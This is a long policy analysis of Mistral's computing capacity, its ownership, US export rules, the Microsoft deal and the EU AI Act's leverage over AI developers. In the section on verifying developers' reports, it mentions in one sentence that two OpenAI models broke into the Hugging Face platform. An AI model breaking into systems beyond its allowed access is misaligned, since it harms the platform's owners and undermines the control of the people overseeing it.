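For now, US rules do not restrict ordinary chip sales to France. The Commerce Department's latest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, adds licence requirements for five countries, none of them European, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that Washington never enforced. That scheme would have put France in the most favoured group of countries, and Poland and most other EU members in a lower one.

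But the new rule also affects how Mistral can use its chips inside France. Anyone supplying advanced chips anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or with a parent company there. The same applies to chips already delivered if their owner later switches them to that use. The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance, the US government's measure of chip power. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 reach the threshold, equivalent to little more than 1% of the cluster at Bruyères-le-Châtel. Data centres that share work as one system count together.

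Mistral's launch post invited Chinese companies to serve Europeans from its platform, but doing so at any significant scale now requires American permission. Hosting an open Chinese model such as GLM-5.2 probably doesn't, because Mistral's customers, not the Chinese developer, use the compute.

The US government might be able to slow Mistral down without a ban. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, says chip manufacturing limits how much new AI capacity can be built, and argues that every chip sent to a competitor such as China is one fewer for American companies. It is writing about China, but the same reasoning applies to France. If the US government told Nvidia to serve American buyers first, Mistral could wait a long time for its orders. Nvidia has good reasons to keep supplying Mistral, because it is also a shareholder.

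### Who owns Mistral?

Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026) names 23 investors:

- **Lead investor:** Samsung Electronics, of South Korea
- **Publicly backed European investors:** the Scaleup Europe Fund, Bpifrance and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg
- **Other European investors:** ASML, BNP Paribas, Belfius, Carmignac, Eurazeo and Korelya Capital
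- **American investors:** PSG Equity, Advent, BlackRock, a16z, General Catalyst, Hillspire, Lightspeed, Nvidia and Salesforce Ventures
- **International or British venture investors:** DST Global, Headline, Index Ventures and Phoenix Court

The Scaleup Europe Fund and PSG co-led the round, and Microsoft did not take part. The Commission set up the fund, of roughly €5 billion, so that large European technology companies would not have to raise money abroad, according to TNW's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (2026).

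None of the new investors can have bought control. The whole round bought about 14% of the company, so Samsung, which had not invested before, must hold less than that. ASML became the main shareholder in September 2025 with 11%, according to École Polytechnique (2025). The new shares would have reduced that to about 9.5%, not counting any ASML bought in this round. Smaller investors can still have board seats or vetoes under a shareholders' agreement, but such agreements are usually private. With so many American funds involved, Mistral might also be near or over SecNumCloud's 39% limit on combined non-EU shareholdings.

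Shareholders can influence what Mistral does next, including whether it can raise more money and whether it sells itself to a larger company, but they cannot switch off its servers. The French government can generally block a non-European buyer from taking control of a company in sensitive technology, which includes AI. Lenders have a more direct claim on the machines, because the seven banks behind Mistral's March loan could probably take over the GPUs if it defaulted, though five of the seven are French.

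### The campus at Fouju

Foreign money has a larger role in Campus AI, a joint venture between Mistral, Bpifrance, Nvidia and MGX, Abu Dhabi's state-owned AI investment fund. Reports often confuse the project with Mistral's own sites. The partners announced it in May 2025 and plan about 12 data centres on 70 hectares of farmland at Fouju, 55 km south-east of Paris. The campus would eventually draw 1.4 GW, about 32 times as much as Mistral's site at Bruyères-le-Châtel.

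*Bilan de la concertation* (Durand and Gillard, 2025), the official report on the public consultation, gives a total cost of €30–50 billion. The first phase, with three data centres, would cost €8 billion. The planners redrew the site after a survey found corn buntings, a protected bird. Building work was due to start in September 2026, and the first phase was due to open in early 2028.

The site now has a grid contract but no working data centre. RTE (2026), the French grid operator, agreed to supply 240 MW by the end of 2027 and 700 MW before the end of 2029. The consultation plan had 700 MW arriving by 2028, so the project will probably grow more slowly than its backers first told residents. In June 2026 the backers nevertheless raised their goal to 3 GW across France and said they would soon choose a second site, according to Gulf Today's *MGX, Mistral and Bpifrance scale Campus AI to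 3GW across France* (2026).

Mistral is a shareholder in the Fouju campus and will also be a tenant. La Clé Publique reported that Mistral has reserved 96 MW there from early 2028, which could rise to 200 MW. That is just too late for its end-of-2027 target, unless Mistral counts a signed reservation as capacity.

Some people at the consultation doubted that the campus would make France much more independent, because most of its shareholders were foreign. Durand and Gillard told the developers to separate arguments about security from arguments about sovereignty, and to explain how they would protect data from foreign law. The developers plan to rent or sell space to French, European and international cloud operators, so an American hyperscaler could operate there alongside Mistral.

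As a part-owner of the buildings, MGX could influence who gets space and how fast the campus grows, but it would have no obvious way to read anyone's files and is unlikely to want to. Abu Dhabi is not an independent counterweight to Washington, since the Emirates excluded Chinese technology in exchange for access to Nvidia and Microsoft products, according to The Decoder. Campus AI's president, Thibaud Desfossés, told Gulf Today that each gigawatt "should compound value in France, not simply flow through it". A campus full of foreign tenants would not meet that standard, and Mensch raised the same worry about supplying electricity to foreign data centres.

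### What is Microsoft buying?

On 21 July 2026, Microsoft and Mistral (2026) announced that Microsoft had made a multibillion-dollar commitment to use part of Mistral's European GPU capacity, which Mistral is expanding with thousands of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. As part of the same deal, Microsoft added Mistral's models to more of its own products, including Foundry, its platform for building AI applications.

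The compute half of Microsoft's deal with Mistral is much better evidence that Microsoft is short of capacity in Europe than that Europeans want a European operator. Microsoft will use the GPUs for AI development and to deliver its own cloud services, and the announcement groups them with Microsoft's leased buildings and other outside suppliers. A customer who wanted to avoid an American operator would gain nothing by buying Mistral's capacity from Microsoft. Hsiao (2026), in *Microsoft's multibillion-dollar Mistral deal gives regulated industries European alternative to US-controlled AI*, interprets the deal as a response to customers who don't want to hand control of their data to American-run infrastructure. That may be true of the models, which customers can run on their own premises.

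The companies have not said how many megawatts are involved. At Mensch's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, $2 billion would pay for about 40 MW, nearly as much as Mistral's whole current site. European customers can use that capacity only through Microsoft. But Mistral might not have been able to finance it without Microsoft, and will keep the data centres when the contract ends.

US law applies again when Microsoft sells the service, because the CLOUD Act covers data that Microsoft controls, whoever owns the building. If a French hospital rents GPUs directly from Mistral, Microsoft has no control over the hospital's files, even if Microsoft's own workloads run on servers in the next row. If the hospital instead buys an Azure service that runs on Mistral's GPUs, Microsoft is its provider, and a US warrant can reach the files as easily as in Microsoft's own data centre. The hospital could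 also run a Mistral model on Azure Local, Microsoft's system for customers' own premises, with no outside connection. Microsoft would then have no data to hand over, but the hospital would still need Microsoft for software updates.

According to the blog post *Sovereign Compute*, Microsoft's French subsidiary told a French Senate hearing under oath in June 2025 that it could not guarantee keeping data from US authorities, even data stored in France. The subsidiary added that it had not yet handed over any such data.

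Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, says that Europe should have the best AI "without compromising control over their data, operations or digital future". He points to Microsoft's 2025 commitments to Europe, which include a promise to fight in court any order to suspend its European cloud services. The promise has some value, but the Anthropic case shows its limits. A company normally has to comply with an export-control order while contesting it, so a customer could be without service for weeks even if Microsoft eventually won.

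### Is partial sovereignty worth paying for?

Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* examined what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell as sovereign AI. It found that these products increase domestic control over infrastructure and data, but often rearrange dependence instead of ending it. Tech Policy Press' *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* adds that the word "sovereign" can justify almost any purchase. It notes that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has been telling governments since 2024 to own the production of their own intelligence, while his company sells most of the chips they would need.

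Mistral also has an interest in how people define sovereignty. Its funding announcement, reproduced in StorageNewsletter's *Mistral Raises €3 Billion to Make Sovereign, Open-Weight AI the Technology Frontier*, defines it as control over data, models, compute and the systems a customer has in production. That list is reasonable for a bank choosing a supplier, but it leaves out who makes the chips and who owns the supplier, the two areas where Mistral is weakest.

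Mensch has never claimed full independence, and other defenders of partial sovereignty think that aiming for it would be a mistake. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* argues that no state can fully achieve domestic control, access to the best technology and coherent policy at once, so governments should negotiate their dependence rather than try to isolate themselves. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI and the European Union's Digital-Sovereignty Trap* (2026) goes further. It opposes excluding cloud providers because of their nationality and calls for Europe to build faster while staying inside the Western system of chip controls. This advice is more useful to Europeans who mainly fear China than to customers who mainly fear restrictions from the US Commerce Department.

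La Clé Publique makes a better case for Mistral. It argues that sovereignty means keeping enough capacity and enough alternatives to have a choice, and that importing chips is a much smaller dependence than importing chips and also renting nearly all computing from foreign hyperscalers. *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes a similar test of whether a region has enough computing capacity of its own to make its dependence reversible.

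Mistral passes that test for individual customers. A company that lost its American AI service could move to Mistral's models and machines, and those machines would keep running for years if chip exports stopped. Mistral doesn't pass for Europe as a whole, because its one 44 MW site, which it also needs for training its own models, could take on only a tiny part of the hyperscalers' European work.

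## Does computing capacity in Europe give it more say over how AI is governed?

More computing capacity probably gives Europe a little more say over how AI is governed, but its main hold over AI developers is its market. The EU AI Act covers any general-purpose AI model that a company offers in the EU, wherever the company trained it. More compute could add to Europe's influence in three ways. Governments can inspect or shut down data centres on their own territory. The EU can enforce its rules more firmly if Europeans have an alternative when an American company withdraws its model. And a region that builds large models may be better at regulating them and harder to leave out of international talks.

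### What the AI Act can do without European compute

The Act's heaviest duties for model developers apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Their developers must test them for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in total. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose such risks, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. The amount of computation used in training is a crude measure of risk, but a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model.

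The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, and its powers do not depend on where the servers are. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) points out that the Office can also order a company to take a model off the EU market. That could cost a large developer far more than the fine.

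Enforcement has started gently. A Commission official promised developers a "constructive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. The Commission was still gathering information in November, when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents they had experienced, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

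Market access has two weaknesses as a source of leverage. A company can avoid the EU's rules by keeping a model out of Europe, but then Europeans can't use it. The AI Act also gives the EU much less power over a model that a developer uses only internally and outside the EU. A government could still regulate such a model if the training cluster were on its territory.

### Inspecting data centres and shutting them down

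Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out what has become the standard case for regulating AI through its hardware. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models, so governments struggle to control them. Chips are different in several ways:

- They are detectable, because training a large model takes thousands of chips in a large building that draws a lot of power.
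- They are excludable, because an owner can physically keep someone from using them.
- They are quantifiable, because an inspector can count the chips and multiply by their speed and the hours they ran.
- They come from a supply chain that a few companies dominate.

In principle, a government could use these properties to see who is building advanced AI, steer capacity towards particular uses and enforce rules. The paper discusses requiring cloud companies to report large training runs, creating an international chip registry, and setting up a system that lets a risky run go ahead only if several parties consent. It offers these as illustrations, and its 19 contributors disagree about which would be desirable.

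Mistral's cluster at Bruyères-le-Châtel fits the theory well. Nobody can hide a 44 MW data centre. France could pass a law requiring Mistral to report any customer whose training run crosses 10^25 operations, send inspectors to check, and cut the power if Mistral refused. (EU law already makes data centres of 500 kW or more report their energy use, but not what their customers compute.)

But France would mostly be inspecting Mistral, because the American developers whose models most worry regulators train them mainly in the United States. European ownership also adds little, since a government can inspect an American company's data centre on its territory as readily as Mistral's. Foreign companies run most large cloud sites in the EU, so EU governments already have authority over far more AI hardware than Mistral will build.

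Strict local rules could also drive customers away. If France alone required reports on large training runs, a developer could rent chips in Virginia instead. Sastry's team listed this kind of evasion as a risk, along with better algorithms, which let developers do more with less compute, and small specialised models that are dangerous despite needing little of it. Another problem has grown since 2024, as developers have made large gains by letting finished models compute for longer on each task. Counts of training operations don't include this computation.

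A more recent argument for inspection is that the EU needs to check what companies report. In November 2026 The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three groups that work on AI policy, wrote to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations. Uuk reports that the groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use and test results. Their concern is reasonable. Gao recounts that two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. But European data centres would help the EU check only the work that companies do in them. For the rest, the EU needs access to developers' records and models, which the Act already allows it to demand.

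Europe's best source of leverage from hardware is probably ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips. Sastry's team identified these machines as one of the bottlenecks in the supply chain. But withholding them would reduce everyone's chip supply, including Mistral's, and ASML relies on American components.

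### What 18,000 chips can train

Suppose Mistral uses all 18,000 chips for a single training run, and each performs 10^15 useful operations per second. Nvidia rates its newest Blackwell chips at about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second for 16-bit numbers, so this assumes they run at 40% of their rated speed, which is normal for large training runs.

18,000 × 10^15 = 1.8 × 10^19 operations per second

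10^25 ÷ (1.8 × 10^19) ≈ 560,000 seconds, or 6.4 days

5 × 10^26 ÷ (1.8 × 10^19) ≈ 28 million seconds, or 321 days

The larger total, 5 × 10^26, is about what the research group Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025. Developers rarely publish these figures, but the largest training runs since then have probably been bigger. A run four times the size of Grok 4's would take the cluster three and a half years. Training with 8-bit numbers could cut these times by up to half, while renting chips to customers would lengthen them.

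Mistral can cross the AI Act's threshold in a week, so any large model it trains at Bruyères-le-Châtel is likely to fall under the Act's strictest rules for models. Matching the biggest American training runs would take more capacity. If Mistral reached its target of 200 MW with similar chips and used all of them together, it could do 5 × 10^26 operations in about ten weeks. That would be at the end of 2027, more than two years after Grok 4.

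### Would an alternative let Europe bargain harder?

If the AI Office ordered OpenAI to withdraw a model, Europe's loss would depend on how much worse the next best model available to its companies was. If the dispute concerned OpenAI alone, the replacement would probably come from Anthropic or Google, and European compute would hardly matter. European compute would start to matter if the dispute were with the US government, or if all the American developers might leave at once.

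The closest thing to a test of this question is the US order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood the reason to be a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop people from using Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities. It had seen only minor results from the technique, which it thought other companies' models could match. Access began to return on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

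Having servers in Europe made no difference. Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for "all users in all regions", which includes its European data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Mistral could not have hosted Fable 5 either, because Anthropic does not release its models for others to run. European compute could only have offered a different model. Mistral's own models or another developer's open model might have been good enough for everyday writing and programming, but so were Anthropic's older models, which stayed available. The loss was greater for banks and hospitals that wanted the strongest tools for finding security flaws in their software, and there is no sign that Europe had an equivalent. European compute would therefore have helped very little in June, though it would have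 helped far more if the order had covered every American model.

Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order singled out foreigners because of the legal tool used, not because it was a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. According to his reconstruction from press reports, officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for everyone, including Americans. When they wanted to compel withdrawal, export control was the strongest tool available at short notice, and export law applies to foreigners. Emergency economic powers require a threat from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is designed to direct production, not to recall a product. Christakis still criticises the result, since an allied defender lost access under an order that did not address American criminals at all.

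His account of the motive is persuasive, so the episode is weak evidence that Washington would cut off AI access to punish Europe for enforcing the AI Act. But a European regulator also has to consider what Washington could do, and the episode showed that it can remove a leading model within hours. In the Commission's immediate response, its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" and called the order a further illustration of why Europe needs technological sovereignty (Foo and Bayer, 2026, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*).

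The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that European researchers drew opposite conclusions. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to develop and run its own capable models, and Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for Airbus-style joint investment. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't compete with models like Mythos and should instead secure access through contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by credible trade threats. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said Mistral had "fallen far behind" over the past two years.

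A contract with Anthropic would not have helped in June, because a company can't promise to disobey its own government. Röttger's trade threats make more sense because they put pressure on Washington directly. His point about investment also weakens the usual case for Mistral Compute, since an American company with billions of euros invested in European data centres has a strong reason to lobby Washington against a cut-off. Hosting American companies may therefore give Europe more bargaining power than replacing them would. But Europeans would also depend more on those companies, so a cut-off would do more harm if the lobbying failed. European-run capacity would limit that harm, provided there was enough of it and someone kept releasing good open models to run on it. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned against counting on companies to keep releasing them.

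### Expertise and a seat at the table

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office had 36 staff in its evaluation unit when its enforcement powers began. Staffing seems to limit the Office more than a shortage of chips does, because evaluating a model takes far less compute than training one, and the Office can require developers to give it access.

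A company that trains large models in Paris could still ease the staff shortage. Engineers who have managed a big training run know what can go wrong and which records to ask for, and some of them may later work for a regulator. This is plausible but would be slow, and it depends on the Office being able to hire people whom AI companies pay very well.

Britain's example suggests that a government can get early access to models by being good at testing them. Anthropic names the UK AI Security Institute among those that tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and doesn't mention the EU's AI Office. Britain probably didn't get this access because of its computing capacity, though its long-established AI research community may well have helped. But early access gave Britain no say over the export order, and British users lost the models along with everyone else.

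There is little evidence that computing capacity brings diplomatic influence over AI. Uuk, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the EU is pursuing a global AI pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN. The EU failed to persuade President Trump before the US midterm elections, but hopes they have improved its chances. Uuk's account gives no reason to think that more European data centres would have changed Trump's mind. Canada proposed an international Technology Stability Board even though it is not a leading compute power.

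### Does a national champion make regulation weaker?

When the EU was negotiating the AI Act in late 2023, Mistral lobbied against strict rules for foundation models, the large models that underlie chatbots. Mensch argued on social media that a two-tier system would discourage innovative newcomers, according to Associated Press' *Microsoft just invested in the OpenAI of Europe* (2024). Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become a Mistral adviser and shareholder, also campaigned against the rules. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for these models.

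Supporters of lighter rules lost on the main point, because the final Act has two tiers, separated by the 10^25 threshold. But it exempts open models below the threshold from some paperwork, which suits Mistral. Less than three months after negotiators reached a deal on the law, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a small investment. This was awkward for anyone who had argued that lighter rules would protect an independent European company.

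In July 2025 Mensch and dozens of other European executives signed an open letter asking the Commission to pause major parts of the Act for two years, including its rules for general-purpose models. Mistral still signed the EU's code of practice for those models later that month, while Meta refused to. The code is voluntary and shows developers how to comply. The executives eventually got part of what they wanted when the EU postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, as Gao reports, but the EU did not delay the rules for general-purpose models.

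Mistral has opposed rules during negotiations but accepted them afterwards, at least on paper. Its signing of the code helps the AI Office, because a much richer American company can't easily call the code unworkable when a smaller European one has signed it.

The greater danger to regulation is that politicians come to need Mistral. According to Christakis, Jordan Bardella, a potential French presidential candidate, urged support for the company after the Anthropic order. The French state already invests in Mistral through Bpifrance and buys from it through Caisse des Dépôts. The AI Office in Brussels handles enforcement against model developers, which gives it some distance from the French government. But the Commission's own Scaleup Europe Fund helped to finance Mistral, a company the AI Office might one day have to fine.
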